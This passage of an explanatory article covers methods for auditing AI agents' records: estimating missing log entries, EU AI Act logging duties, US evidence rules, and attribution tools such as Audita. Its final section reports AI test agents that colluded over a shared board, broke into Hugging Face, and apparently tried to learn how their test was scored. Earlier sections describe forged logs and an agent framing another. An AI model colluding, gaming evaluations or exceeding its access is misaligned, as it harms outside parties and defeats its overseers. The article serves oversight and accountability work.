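The auditor can also give a range, as *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) proposes. This requires limits on the *odds ratio* between the logs, which is 1 if they are independent and higher if they tend to record the same actions. With two logs, the number of missing actions is the odds ratio times the ordinary estimate. If the auditor can justify a ratio between 1 and 2, the range for the first example is 8 to 16 missing emails. In the second example the true ratio is nearly 5, so the same limits would give about 3 to 6 missing emails when there are actually 14.

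### A test with real losses

Theodoro tested the method on agents' logs in five studies, fixing the estimator and the success criteria before each one (*pre-registration*). In the fifth study, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions and sent the tool calls to a simulated workplace. One program used a gateway and the other connected directly, and they shared no numbering. The workplace counted every action in a ledger, which the estimator never read.

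The estimator had three kinds of record:

| Record | What it held | Why actions were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's reports | Calls as reported by the program that made them | The relay carrying the reports was down |
| Receiver's access log | Calls as they arrived | A second relay was down |
| End state | Data and outgoing messages left at the end of the run | A later action had overwritten or undone the earlier one |

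In the main condition, Theodoro killed both relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run lasted about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. On average, 19% of the actions were missing from the sender's reports, 30% were missing from the access log, and 6.8% were missing from all three records.

Since the first two logs failed together, the estimator combined them into one list and used the end state as the other. The formula is then the same as for the two email logs:

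```
missing = (only in the logs × only in the end state) / in both
```

The estimator also widened its interval to allow for outages that remove many records at once.

Theodoro planned 300 runs in this condition and excluded 23 that broke rules on timing and other matters. In the other 277, the 95% interval contained the true count 269 times, or 97%. The lower end of the uncertainty range around that share was 94.4%, which met the criterion of at least 90%, although Theodoro had predicted a failure. If the 23 excluded runs count as misses, the share is 269 of 300, with an uncertainty range of 85.7% to 92.6%. That range includes 90%, so under the registration, the result counts as "not shown".

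The stricter figure is probably too harsh. Most of the discarded runs took place around the time the test laptop slept or while it was on battery, according to its power log. Twenty of the 23 discarded runs left a full record, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them. Including those 19 would bring the total to 288 of 300, but Theodoro calculated this only after seeing the results. All the runs also used one rig and reused the same recorded sessions, so they were less varied than 300 separate tests would be.

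The estimates themselves were fairly close, with a median error of 3.9 actions, but they depended on the end state. Without the end state, the sender's reports and the access log gave an interval that contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The estimate was 54 actions too low on average because the two logs had lost the same actions in the same outages, as in the second email example. The result still looked precise because half of the intervals were less than four actions wide.

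### Failures without warning

In the other four studies, a live agent worked through queues of tickets, and Theodoro simulated missing records by removing entries from the agent's complete logs. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true count.

| Problem | With the problem | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, customer tickets | 89.3% | 94.8% |
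| The same, infrastructure tickets | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A batch tool whose actions no log lists separately | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| 20% more loss among actions the end state can't show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

Inexact matching fails because different actions can look alike. If an agent refunds the same customer $50 twice, an auditor may match one log's record of the first refund with another log's record of the second, which makes the logs appear to overlap more than they do. A single test can miss this problem. Matching by effect passed for customer tickets with the set of random losses Theodoro had registered, and failed only when Theodoro repeated the test with 30 new sets.

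The batch tool let the agent run a script of many operations in one call, and the logs recorded each call as one entry. Theodoro had expected the agent to use the tool for 5% to 30% of its actions, but the actual figure was 86%. The intervals were more than eight times as wide as in sessions without the tool, which might make a careful reader suspicious but wouldn't reveal the cause. Giving each scripted action its own record fixed the estimate. In the next study, the scripts' actions had separate records, but when a log lost all of one script's records together, the share fell to 46.9%.

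The fourth problem could arise at the accounting firm if the auditor used the agent's "sent" folder as the end state. If the agent deletes some messages after sending them, and the logs are slightly more likely to lose those messages too, the estimate will be too low. A slight bias of this kind is more dangerous than a large one because it is harder to notice. With 20% more loss, the intervals were hardly wider than usual. With 80% more, about 91% of them contained the true count, but they were about 1,900 actions wide on average, which is obviously too wide to be useful.

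Theodoro found a fix for records lost in blocks, and the fifth study used it. Widening the interval according to how much the records varied between sessions brought the share back to 95.2%, but made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide.

### Sequence counters

A simpler method is to number the actions and count the gaps. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes an internet standard that does this with signed message numbers. The numbering restarts at 1 after each reboot, so a reader also needs the number of the reboot session. If messages numbered in a single sequence go to different collectors, a gap at one collector could mean that a message was lost or that it was sent to another collector.

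Gaps also can't reveal the loss of the newest records, which only shortens the log. An auditor who can get the last number from a trusted source can read off the total and has no need of statistics. Otherwise the auditor has to estimate how many records are missing at the end, as Theodoro's counter did in this simulated comparison:

| How records went missing | Three-log estimate | Sequence counter |
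|---|---|---|
| One at a time, independently | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| More often for actions the end state can't show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| In blocks of 12 | 57.4% | 0% |
| At one rate shared by all three logs of a session | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that numbers them | 92.6% | 0.2% |

(These runs used other random losses, so two of the figures differ slightly from those above.)

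The counter is better than capture-recapture when one trusted component numbers every action and records disappear independently. In that case, its intervals were about a third narrower. It also shows roughly when a missing action happened, because the records on either side of the gap survive. Capture-recapture is better when actions come from several systems that don't share a numbering, or when some actions can bypass the component that assigns the numbers.

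In the live rig, the capture-recapture estimate was closer to the truth than the counter's in 223 of 277 runs. Part of that advantage came from the end state, which only capture-recapture used.

### Six conditions to check first

Because the estimate gives no reliable sign of its own failure, Theodoro lists six conditions that a reviewer has to check in the system's design. The reviewer asks where actions start, which routes they can take, how each log reaches its store and what the logs could lose together. At the accounting firm, the checks might look like this:

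| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| 1. No counter of all actions is available | Ask whether one trusted component already numbers every action; if so, use its numbers |
| 2. Records can be matched exactly | Confirm that software outside the model's control stamps an identifier on each action and that the logs keep it |
| 3. At least two logs list every action on every route, and no log loses a batch as one | Run a script that sends ten emails, count the entries, then interrupt the logging and count again |
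| 4. One record is of a different kind | Look for a record of results, such as the sent folder, that doesn't come from the same reporting software |
| 5. That record shows the actions the logs lose together as often as it shows the rest | Find out which actions people or agents later delete or overwrite, and whether outages tend to hit those |
| 6. The interval allows for loss in blocks | Find out whether one outage can remove many records, and whether the analyst widened the interval for it |

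For the last two checks, a reviewer needs to know how the logging software fails. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, part of the documentation for a common system for collecting log data, lists several ordinary causes of loss. The collector drops new data when its queue is full, and by default it discards data it still can't send after retrying for five minutes. If it crashes, it loses whatever it held only in memory. Each of these failures can remove many records at once, and two logs that share a collector can lose the same actions.

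The fifth condition is the hardest to establish. In Theodoro's rig, the end state showed 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session but 81% of those from the last fifth, because later actions had overwritten earlier ones. An outage that hit every session near its start would have made the estimate too low. But the sessions started at different times, so each outage hit them at different stages. Over all the runs, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others. A firm whose agents all start work at 9:00 couldn't assume that these two percentages would be so close.

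Theodoro's software can use a map of the logs to check part of the list, such as whether each route has at least two logs and whether they all arrive through one pipeline. It can't check whether the map is accurate or includes every route.

### What the number is good for

Suppose the firm estimates that eight emails are missing from its logs. The people on the payroll list would want to know whether one of the eight disclosed their salaries to a stranger. They can't learn that from the estimate, which would be the same whether the emails were harmless reminders or leaks. It doesn't show which emails are missing, who sent them or whether any broke a rule.

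The firm could make a separate estimate for each agent to see whose actions go unrecorded most often, but each estimate would rest on fewer matches. The U.S. Census Bureau dropped its county estimates from the 2020 survey partly because the sample was too small. An estimate also does not correct the log. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025), the bureau's survey neither examines why census errors occurred nor changes the census data.

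An estimate of zero doesn't prove that the logs are complete, either. In two of Theodoro's runs, the logs were missing actions, but the formula added nothing because the end state held nothing that the logs lacked. The method also can't count actions that had no chance of reaching any log, such as salaries pasted into a calendar invitation that nobody monitors. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that an agent's own records can't establish coverage, and because of these limits, the method doesn't solve that problem.

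The method is also easy to sabotage. When Theodoro forged 5% of the entries in all three simulated logs, none of the intervals contained the true count. The test on the live rig did not include an adversary.

The estimate is more useful for deciding how far to trust the logs. If about 8% of emails are missing, an investigator who finds no record of a leak should also search the recipients' mailboxes, and the firm should repair its logging before claiming any level of coverage. An estimated total can also be evidence when the scale of events is in dispute. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) mentions capture-recapture estimates among the evidence at the trial of the former Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević. The dispute over the payroll list concerns a single email, so the firm needs the record of that email to resolve it.

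## What do laws, standards and courts require of these records?

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications or scoring people for credit, and systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Emailing year-end papers to a lawyer falls under neither annex, so the Act's logging rules probably wouldn't apply to the accounting firm's document agent or its 14:02 email. They would apply to a recruiting agent that the firm used to filter job applications.

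### The text of the AI Act

A high-risk AI system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's official online copy of *Article 12* of the EU AI Act. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help both the *provider* (which develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the *deployer* (which uses it) monitor the system.

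Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for the recruiting agent.

Two other articles cover storage. Under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the deployer. If a software company hosts the recruiting agent and holds all its logs, Article 26 does not require the accounting firm to keep any. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period.

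Suppose the recruiting agent rejects an applicant and its log reads "application 114 rejected, 09:12". These articles don't require the provider to name the writer of that entry, protect it from alteration, save it before the rejection goes out, or show that no other rejection is missing from the log.

Companies that sell logging tools sometimes describe Article 12 as stricter than it is. Containment AI (2026) presents it as asking for a log captured at the moment of the action, in a form that can withstand scrutiny as evidence, but the text contains neither condition. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a tool that signs agents' logs, acknowledges that the word "tamper-proof" doesn't appear in Article 12. Its claim that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could have secretly altered it is too strong, since courts regularly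 admit ordinary business records.

A better legal argument for tamper evidence is that Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A regulator might decide that a log that any administrator can edit isn't good enough for a system that helps decide who gets a job. But this would be an interpretation of general wording, and a court might reject it. Vendors can fairly recommend signed logs, but they shouldn't tell customers that Article 12 expressly requires them.

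### When the duties begin

The logging duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. They left the wording of Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 unchanged.

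If a provider starts selling the recruiting agent before December 2027, the duties will apply only after a significant change to its design, even for copies sold after that date. This exemption may not last long for agents, because a provider that replaces the underlying language model every few months will struggle to argue that the design has stayed the same. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

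The rules for products may also vary by sector. The Commission can limit the logging duties for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Machinery now falls under a separate regulation, and the Commission must add comparable requirements to it by August 2028.

### Records after a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if somebody died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, which will help if several companies hold the logs.

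The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 doesn't mention logs, so a provider might argue that deleting an old log doesn't alter the system. Because the minimum retention period for logs is six months, an applicant who discovers after seven months that the recruiting agent rejected everyone over 50 may also find that the firm has lawfully deleted the evidence.

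The July amendment helps in some cases by giving the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can copy or seal these companies' records during an inspection. It can also order them to retain data and documents, but such an order can't restore a log that a company has already deleted.

*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. The amendment didn't postpone that article, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The duty to report therefore seems to apply already, but to no clearly defined systems until December 2027.

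### Standards and other drafts

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Following the draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), doesn't yet give providers that presumption. CEN, the European standards organisation responsible for the draft, sent it to its members for comment in May 2026 and lists publication for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin.

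A requirement for tamper evidence would most likely appear in the draft's clause on log protection. The draft would also base the retention period on the kind of harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs until someone could identify and attribute it, which might preserve the evidence for the applicant who complains after seven months.

The draft's definitions could mislead a buyer, however. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is much broader than the absence of later changes, so a hash chain alone can't establish it. It describes traceability as the ability to check that a system worked like the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could allow that check without showing who approved a particular rejection.

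The European draft builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that voting on that draft closed on 10 February 2026 and that the standard had reached its final draft by June. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 for June 2027.

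The internet drafts are more specific about agents. Kasselman's draft, now the IETF working-group document AIMS, states that audit records must be tamper-evident. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that "MUST" in such a draft sets a condition for software that implements the draft but creates no legal duty. AIMS also lets each organisation choose its own policy and compliance criteria. A firm could therefore protect its records as AIMS requires and still have no rule about who may receive a payroll list.

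Kuehlewind and Birkholz pay more attention to who writes the record. In their architecture, the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, and shared identifiers link these records. The records cover conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. The outside service records the request it received, even if the agent reported sending something different. A separate auditing service signs the records and registers them in an external public log. The company running the agent may also run the recorder. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recognise that the two could then collude, and they rely on that log as a safeguard. Theirs is an individual proposal, and the May 2026 version was set to expire on 19 November.

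Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 also contributed to a voluntary list of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of the principles is auditability.

The table compares the AI Act and three of the drafts with the properties of a witness record.

| Property | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (law, not yet applicable) | prEN 18229-1 (draft standard) | AIMS (working-group draft) | Kuehlewind and Birkholz (individual draft) |
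|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to one action and decision | Not required | No separate clause | Action and permission, without the exact arguments | Shared identifiers link intent, permission and action |
| Anchoring before the effect | Not required | No separate clause | Not among the minimum fields | Registration before records leave the operating environment |
| Independent writer | Not required | No separate clause | Not among the minimum fields | Separate auditing service, and records from outside services |
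| Integrity | Not stated | Clause on log protection | Tamper evidence required | Signatures and a public log, depending on the auditor's needs |
| Coverage | Events relevant to set purposes; no proof that none is missing | Provider works out which events to log | No field reveals an unrecorded action | Several parties record the same interaction |

### How US courts test a machine's record

Courts usually require little to admit computer records. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. For a computer record, a witness can describe the system and show that it produces an accurate result. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of appearing in court. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data, which experts usually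 authenticate by comparing hashes.

If the dispute over the payroll list reached a federal court, an engineer could certify the gate's record of the 14:02 email. The certificate would establish where the record came from, but the client could still argue that the gate was unreliable or had relied on a false label. Matching hashes would show only that the court's copy was the same as the file the engineer copied, and would not reveal edits made to that file before it was copied.

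*Hearsay* is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies. A gate's timestamp on a record usually isn't hearsay, because no person made the statement. A note in which Okafor explains the approval could be hearsay, but the exception for routine business records may let it in if someone with knowledge of the event wrote it at about the time it happened. The exception doesn't apply if the other side shows that the circumstances make the note untrustworthy.

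Under Rule 803(7), a party in an American court may also use the absence of an entry to prove that something didn't happen, provided that the organisation regularly recorded events of that kind. The firm could offer its log as evidence that the agent sent no email at 14:20. The client could object that the log was untrustworthy, for example because it had lost entries in a test.

A civil court usually needs to decide only which account is more likely, so it may accept a conclusion that an auditor following *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* would call UNDECIDABLE. Even a log without proof of coverage can help the court decide which account is more likely.

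If a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them for a lawsuit, and nobody can restore or replace them, a court can order measures to repair the harm under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The court may presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. If the deletion was merely careless, the people on the payroll list could still bear much of the uncertainty.

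In August 2025, a federal rules committee published another proposal, Rule 707, for comment. It would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. An AI system's opinion about why the payroll list went out might need to pass that test, but a record showing only that the mail gate allowed the message probably wouldn't need to.

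### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

English law admits computer records and also presumes that the computer worked. The Post Office's prosecutions of the people who ran its branches show what can go wrong when the party relying on the presumption also controls the records.

Fujitsu supplied the Post Office with an accounting system called Horizon, which branches began using in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. By 2015, courts in the UK had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It also controlled access to the evidence of Horizon's faults.

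In 2010, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison while pregnant after being convicted of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had tried to obtain more data about possible faults in Horizon. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because of serious failures of investigation and disclosure. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

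Tamper-evident logs could have exposed some of the remote changes if someone outside the Post Office and Fujitsu had held the hashes. They wouldn't have corrected a false shortfall that Horizon had calculated. To challenge such a figure, a subpostmaster needed records from another source, such as a bank, or the reports of known faults that the Post Office failed to disclose.

Until April 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England to show that a computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document they wanted to use. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, reasoning that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by incorrect data entry. After the repeal, courts again presumed that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants could challenge this presumption,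 but the other side often held the evidence they needed.

Restoring section 69 might not prevent another Horizon scandal. A prosecutor could often satisfy the section with a routine statement that the computer was working, and the person signing the statement might sincerely believe it. A duty to disclose known faults, error reports and records of remote access would give the defence evidence to test. For an AI agent, the disclosure could include the decision gate's crash history, failed replays and the results of coverage tests.

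The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption in criminal cases from January to April 2025, but the call itself didn't change the law. Deciding which evidence a new rule should cover is difficult, and the ministry suggested leaving out everyday material such as text messages and photographs. A witness record would be hard to classify on that basis. Its copy of the lawyer's address resembles an ordinary message, but software produced the decision to allow the email, and a defendant may need to challenge how the software reached it.

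## What can investigators establish from the records after harm?

Suppose the accounting firm gives an investigator everything it kept about the 14:02 email. From those records, the investigator has to make a finding about who did what and whether the firm's policy allowed it. Nian and colleagues write such a finding as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and any one of its five parts can fail even if the other four are sound.

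| Part | Question | How it could fail in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | The log lists the email but not its attachments |
| c, the context | What led up to it? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the gate blocked |
| ν, compliance | Did it follow the policy? | No record contains a fact that the policy depends on |
| r, the responsible party | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the document agent but not Okafor, who asked for the email |
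| σ, integrity | Can a reader trust the records? | An administrator could have edited them |

The context is often hard to recover because, when a log shows no approval, either nobody approved the email or somebody did and the software didn't record it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of every stage but regard the problem as unsolved.

The integrity of records can be graded on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even signed records are not protected against tampering by a firm that holds its own signing key, so an investigator should also ask whether anyone outside the firm kept an old hash.

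### One missing field

Suppose the firm's policy requires a manager to approve any email containing personal data, but the log stores the approver's account name and not their role. Even with thousands of approvals on record, the investigator can't tell from the log whether a manager or a trainee gave any of them.

Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that if a policy depends on a field, and that field is missing from every step that could help decide the policy, the result is ⊥ (undecidable). Adding more entries that also lack the field doesn't change the result.

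Taken literally, the proposition is a little too strict. If a reliable log shows that nobody approved the email, the email broke the policy, whatever roles people had. The investigator may also be able to find the missing role in another source, such as the staff directory for that date. But nobody can later add a field that no system stored. Before anything goes wrong, a firm should therefore list the facts that each policy depends on and check that its records include them.

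### When the logs are missing

Sometimes the investigator has only the agents' output, with no record of which agent wrote what, for example because somebody pasted it into a report. Nian and colleagues describe a method for this called *implicit execution tracing*. While an agent writes, the software slightly shifts its choice of words according to that agent's secret key. An auditor with the keys later slides a window along the text, scores how well each key fits, and looks for the points where the best-fitting key changes.

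In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When every agent's name was removed, attribution succeeded only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. That may be enough to suggest where investigators could look next, but it is far too low to justify blaming an agent.

The method also has to be set up in advance, because it works only on text that the agents wrote with the keys in use. At the accounting firm, it might show which agent wrote the cover note, but it couldn't show which agent attached the payroll list, whether the email complied with policy, or whether somebody had altered the surviving records.

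Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, simulated 1.35 million payment disputes to explore how much difference better logs make. In each dispute, a simulated AI agent recommended what to do, and the organisation using it had some combination of logs, access to the model and support from the vendor. After a failure, the program checked whether the available evidence was enough to reconstruct what had happened.

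| Logs of the agent's inputs and outputs | Failures diagnosed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Partial | 37.4% |
| Complete | 78.6% |

These percentages depend on rules that Lim wrote, so they don't predict how often real investigators will succeed. They also don't isolate the effect of the logs, because they are averages over 20 selected combinations of access, and the combinations with better logs may have had other advantages. Control over the model's version, for example, made an even larger difference, with diagnosis succeeding in 5.3% of failures when the version was not fixed and in 99.9% when it was.

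Lim presents the study as a check that the idea can be measured. It can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which records seem worth testing first. Researchers could measure the real effect of logs by planting known faults in a working system and giving investigators different amounts of evidence.

### Finding out which command mattered

Even with complete logs, a list of participants doesn't show whose involvement affected the outcome. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a method for determining this. They designed it for AI systems that command robots in factories and warehouses, but it also covers agents that only exchange messages.

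Each message contains its author's name, its content, the effect the author expects it to have, and hashes that cite the earlier messages the author acted on. The author signs all of this. By citing a message, the author admits to having acted on it, so investigators don't have to guess from the timing that one message led to another.

A recorder adds the messages to a Merkle tree and publishes its root at regular intervals. After an incident, a checking program sorts the messages into three groups: those that pass every check, those that fail at least one, and those that other messages cite but nobody can produce. Only messages in the first group count as evidence against anyone.

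The analysis then takes five steps:

1. The operator defines the harm as a condition that is either true or false, such as "a payroll file reached somebody outside the firm".
2. The program follows the citations backwards from the harm and collects every message that could have contributed.
3. It checks whether each command had its expected effect, and whether that effect carried through to the harm. Commands that fail this check drop out.
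4. It works out which of the remaining commands made a difference, and gives each a grade between 0 and 1.
5. It reruns the events without each suspected cause. If the harm doesn't become less likely by a margin fixed in advance, the program doesn't report that cause.

The third step matters because a command that worked and one that failed can look the same in a log. Suppose two agents order the mail tool to send the payroll list, but one has lost its access, so its order does nothing. An investigator who reads only the orders can't tell that one of them failed.

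In the fifth step, which Du and Chen call replay, the agents have to run again. This is more demanding than replaying a gate's decision, which only reapplies a policy to recorded inputs. The result is exact only if the operator can restore the same models, settings and random numbers, and runs one test at a time. Running several tests together changes how the computer rounds numbers, which can change a model's output. With a model rented from a provider, the operator can only repeat the test many times and report how confident it is in the difference.

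### Two commands, each enough for the harm

A small case is the easiest way to understand the grades in the fourth step. Suppose a document agent and a filing agent each tell the mail tool to send the payroll list to the lawyer. The tool sends the list once, whether it receives one order or both, and in this case it receives both.

| Orders the mail tool receives | Is the list sent? |
|---|---|
| Both | Yes |
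| Only the document agent's | Yes |
| Only the filing agent's | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Under the usual test, an action caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, neither agent caused the harm here, because the list would have gone out on the other's order alone. That can't be right, since nothing but the two orders caused the list to be sent.

Du and Chen instead look for a minimal set of commands whose removal would have prevented the harm, where "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do. They use this formula, which comes from earlier work by Chockler and Halpern:

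```
ρ = 1 / (|X*| + |W*|)
```

X* is the minimal set, and |X*| is the number of commands in it. W* contains any other facts that the test must hold fixed at their actual values. Here X* contains both commands and W* is empty, so each agent's grade is 1/(2 + 0), or 1/2. If an agent has commands in several such sets, it gets the highest of the resulting grades.

The grades aren't shares of the blame, even though the two halves here add up to 1. If the mail tool had required both orders before sending anything, removing either one would have prevented the leak, and each agent would get a grade of 1. If there had been three agents and any one of their orders had been enough, each would get 1/3.

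If somebody deletes the filing agent's order after the recorder has published a root that covers it, the document agent's grade becomes a range from 1/2 to 1, because the remaining evidence no longer rules out that it caused the leak alone. By the same calculation, the filing agent's range is 0 to 1/2. The deletion doesn't clear the filing agent, and Audita reports whose message is missing. An investigator who gives each agent the benefit of the doubt would use the lower end of each range.

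### Why a cause isn't necessarily at fault

A dishonest agent can turn an innocent one into a real cause of harm. Suppose the document agent posts a routine notice whenever a client's folder is ready. The filing agent watches for this notice. When it appears, the filing agent sends the payroll list to a stranger and cites the notice as its reason. Without the notice, it behaves normally.

The leak would not have happened without the notice, so the document agent gets a grade of 1. Rerunning the events confirms that grade. Every signature is valid and nobody has altered the log, so better record-keeping wouldn't help.

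In a second version, a faulty scheduled job is already going to send out the payroll list. The attacker, the filing agent, changes the job so that it runs only if the document agent posts its notice. The document agent posts the notice and the list goes out. The filing agent's change didn't cause the leak, because the job would have sent the list anyway. But the change made the leak depend on the notice, so the document agent again gets a grade of 1.

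For this reason, Audita finds an agent culpable only if it contributed to the harm and broke a duty that applied to it. Audita checks for a breach using the agent's own signed messages, any required message it failed to send, and the inputs it received, and ignores what other agents claim about it. Posting a routine notice breaks no duty, so the document agent is involved but not culpable. Du and Chen prove that an agent that followed its duties is never found culpable, however many others conspire against it. In 600 simulated attacks of these two kinds, the victim's involvement rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable.

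The program can also identify which agent framed the victim. It compares each agent's actions with a declared standard of normal behaviour, then finds the departures that made the victim's action decisive.

This protection makes the verdict depend heavily on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty in their test incidents, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of them. At the accounting firm, the payroll list was labelled "year-end paper". The agent did nothing wrong if its duty was to send only files with that label, but it is culpable if its duty was to open each file and look for salaries. The firm chooses between these duties, and the people on the payroll list have good reason to question its choice.

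The rule also cannot catch everything, because an agent may follow every duty, reason sensibly and still pick the wrong file. Du and Chen prove that if such honest errors are possible, no standard applied to the records alone can both clear every agent that followed its duties and convict every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. Doing both would require knowing the right answer to the agent's task. An investigation may therefore find the cause of the harm but no culpable agent. Whether the firm was at fault for relying on the agent is a question Du and Chen leave to human and legal judgement.

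### Three assumptions and a limit on size

Du and Chen's guarantees hold only if the operator can rerun the system exactly, agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. They still hold if an agent misuses its own key, because the misconduct is then signed with that key.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet, and an agent can't be fully cleared unless it holds, because an unrecorded message could have changed the result. To test what happens when it fails, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in a simulation to unrecorded channels. The program could no longer trace part of the responsibility, but it didn't shift any of it onto the wrong agents.

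The exact calculation is also practical only for small incidents. It took 0.92 seconds with eight commands that might have contributed to the harm, and 62 seconds with 14. The time roughly doubles with each extra command, so 30 commands would take about a month and a half.

### How well does it work?

Most existing methods use a language model to identify a single culprit from the log. Du and Chen cite results from Who&When, a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, on which the best language-model judges identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. They compared Audita with such judges in three settings: a team of language models solving school maths problems, simulated robot accidents that they built from 42 public accident records, and Who&When itself.

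| Test | Audita | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Maths team, error in the grades (lower is better) | 0.159 | 0.589 |
| Robot accidents, error in the grades (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.303 to 0.343 |
| Who&When, right agent (higher is better) | 40.8% | 41.3% to 51.1% |
| Who&When, right step (higher is better) | 32.1% | 25.5% to 33.7% |

The first two rows are less impressive than they look because the "true" grades in both tests come from the same definitions of cause and duty that Audita applies. A perfect score on the robot accidents shows that the program computes those definitions correctly, but a court or an engineer might still disagree with them. When Du and Chen removed the duties from the program, its error on the maths team rose to 0.408, the same as for a simple method that removes one step at a time.

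Who&When is the fairer test of ordinary investigations. Its logs are unsigned and can't be rerun, so a reduced version of Audita could only read them. This version did about as well as the weaker judges at naming the agent at fault. An investigator who receives a plain log after an accident therefore shouldn't expect much from the method, because its advantage depends on preparations the operator has to make beforehand.

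Some results are useful even to readers who reject these definitions. In the maths team, 138 of the 145 failures that Du and Chen classified had two joint causes: one agent made an error, and another, which was responsible for combining the answers properly, let it through. A method that names only one culprit will miss one of these causes. Audita identified no culprit in 300 accidents that had none, whereas the judges named one in every run, even though the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer.

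### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators usually work with records that lack these features. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside inquiry into what the agents did. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

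The OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tasks, but many were impossible to complete. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible.

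The investigators' two main sources, both supplied by OpenAI, were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts recording what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

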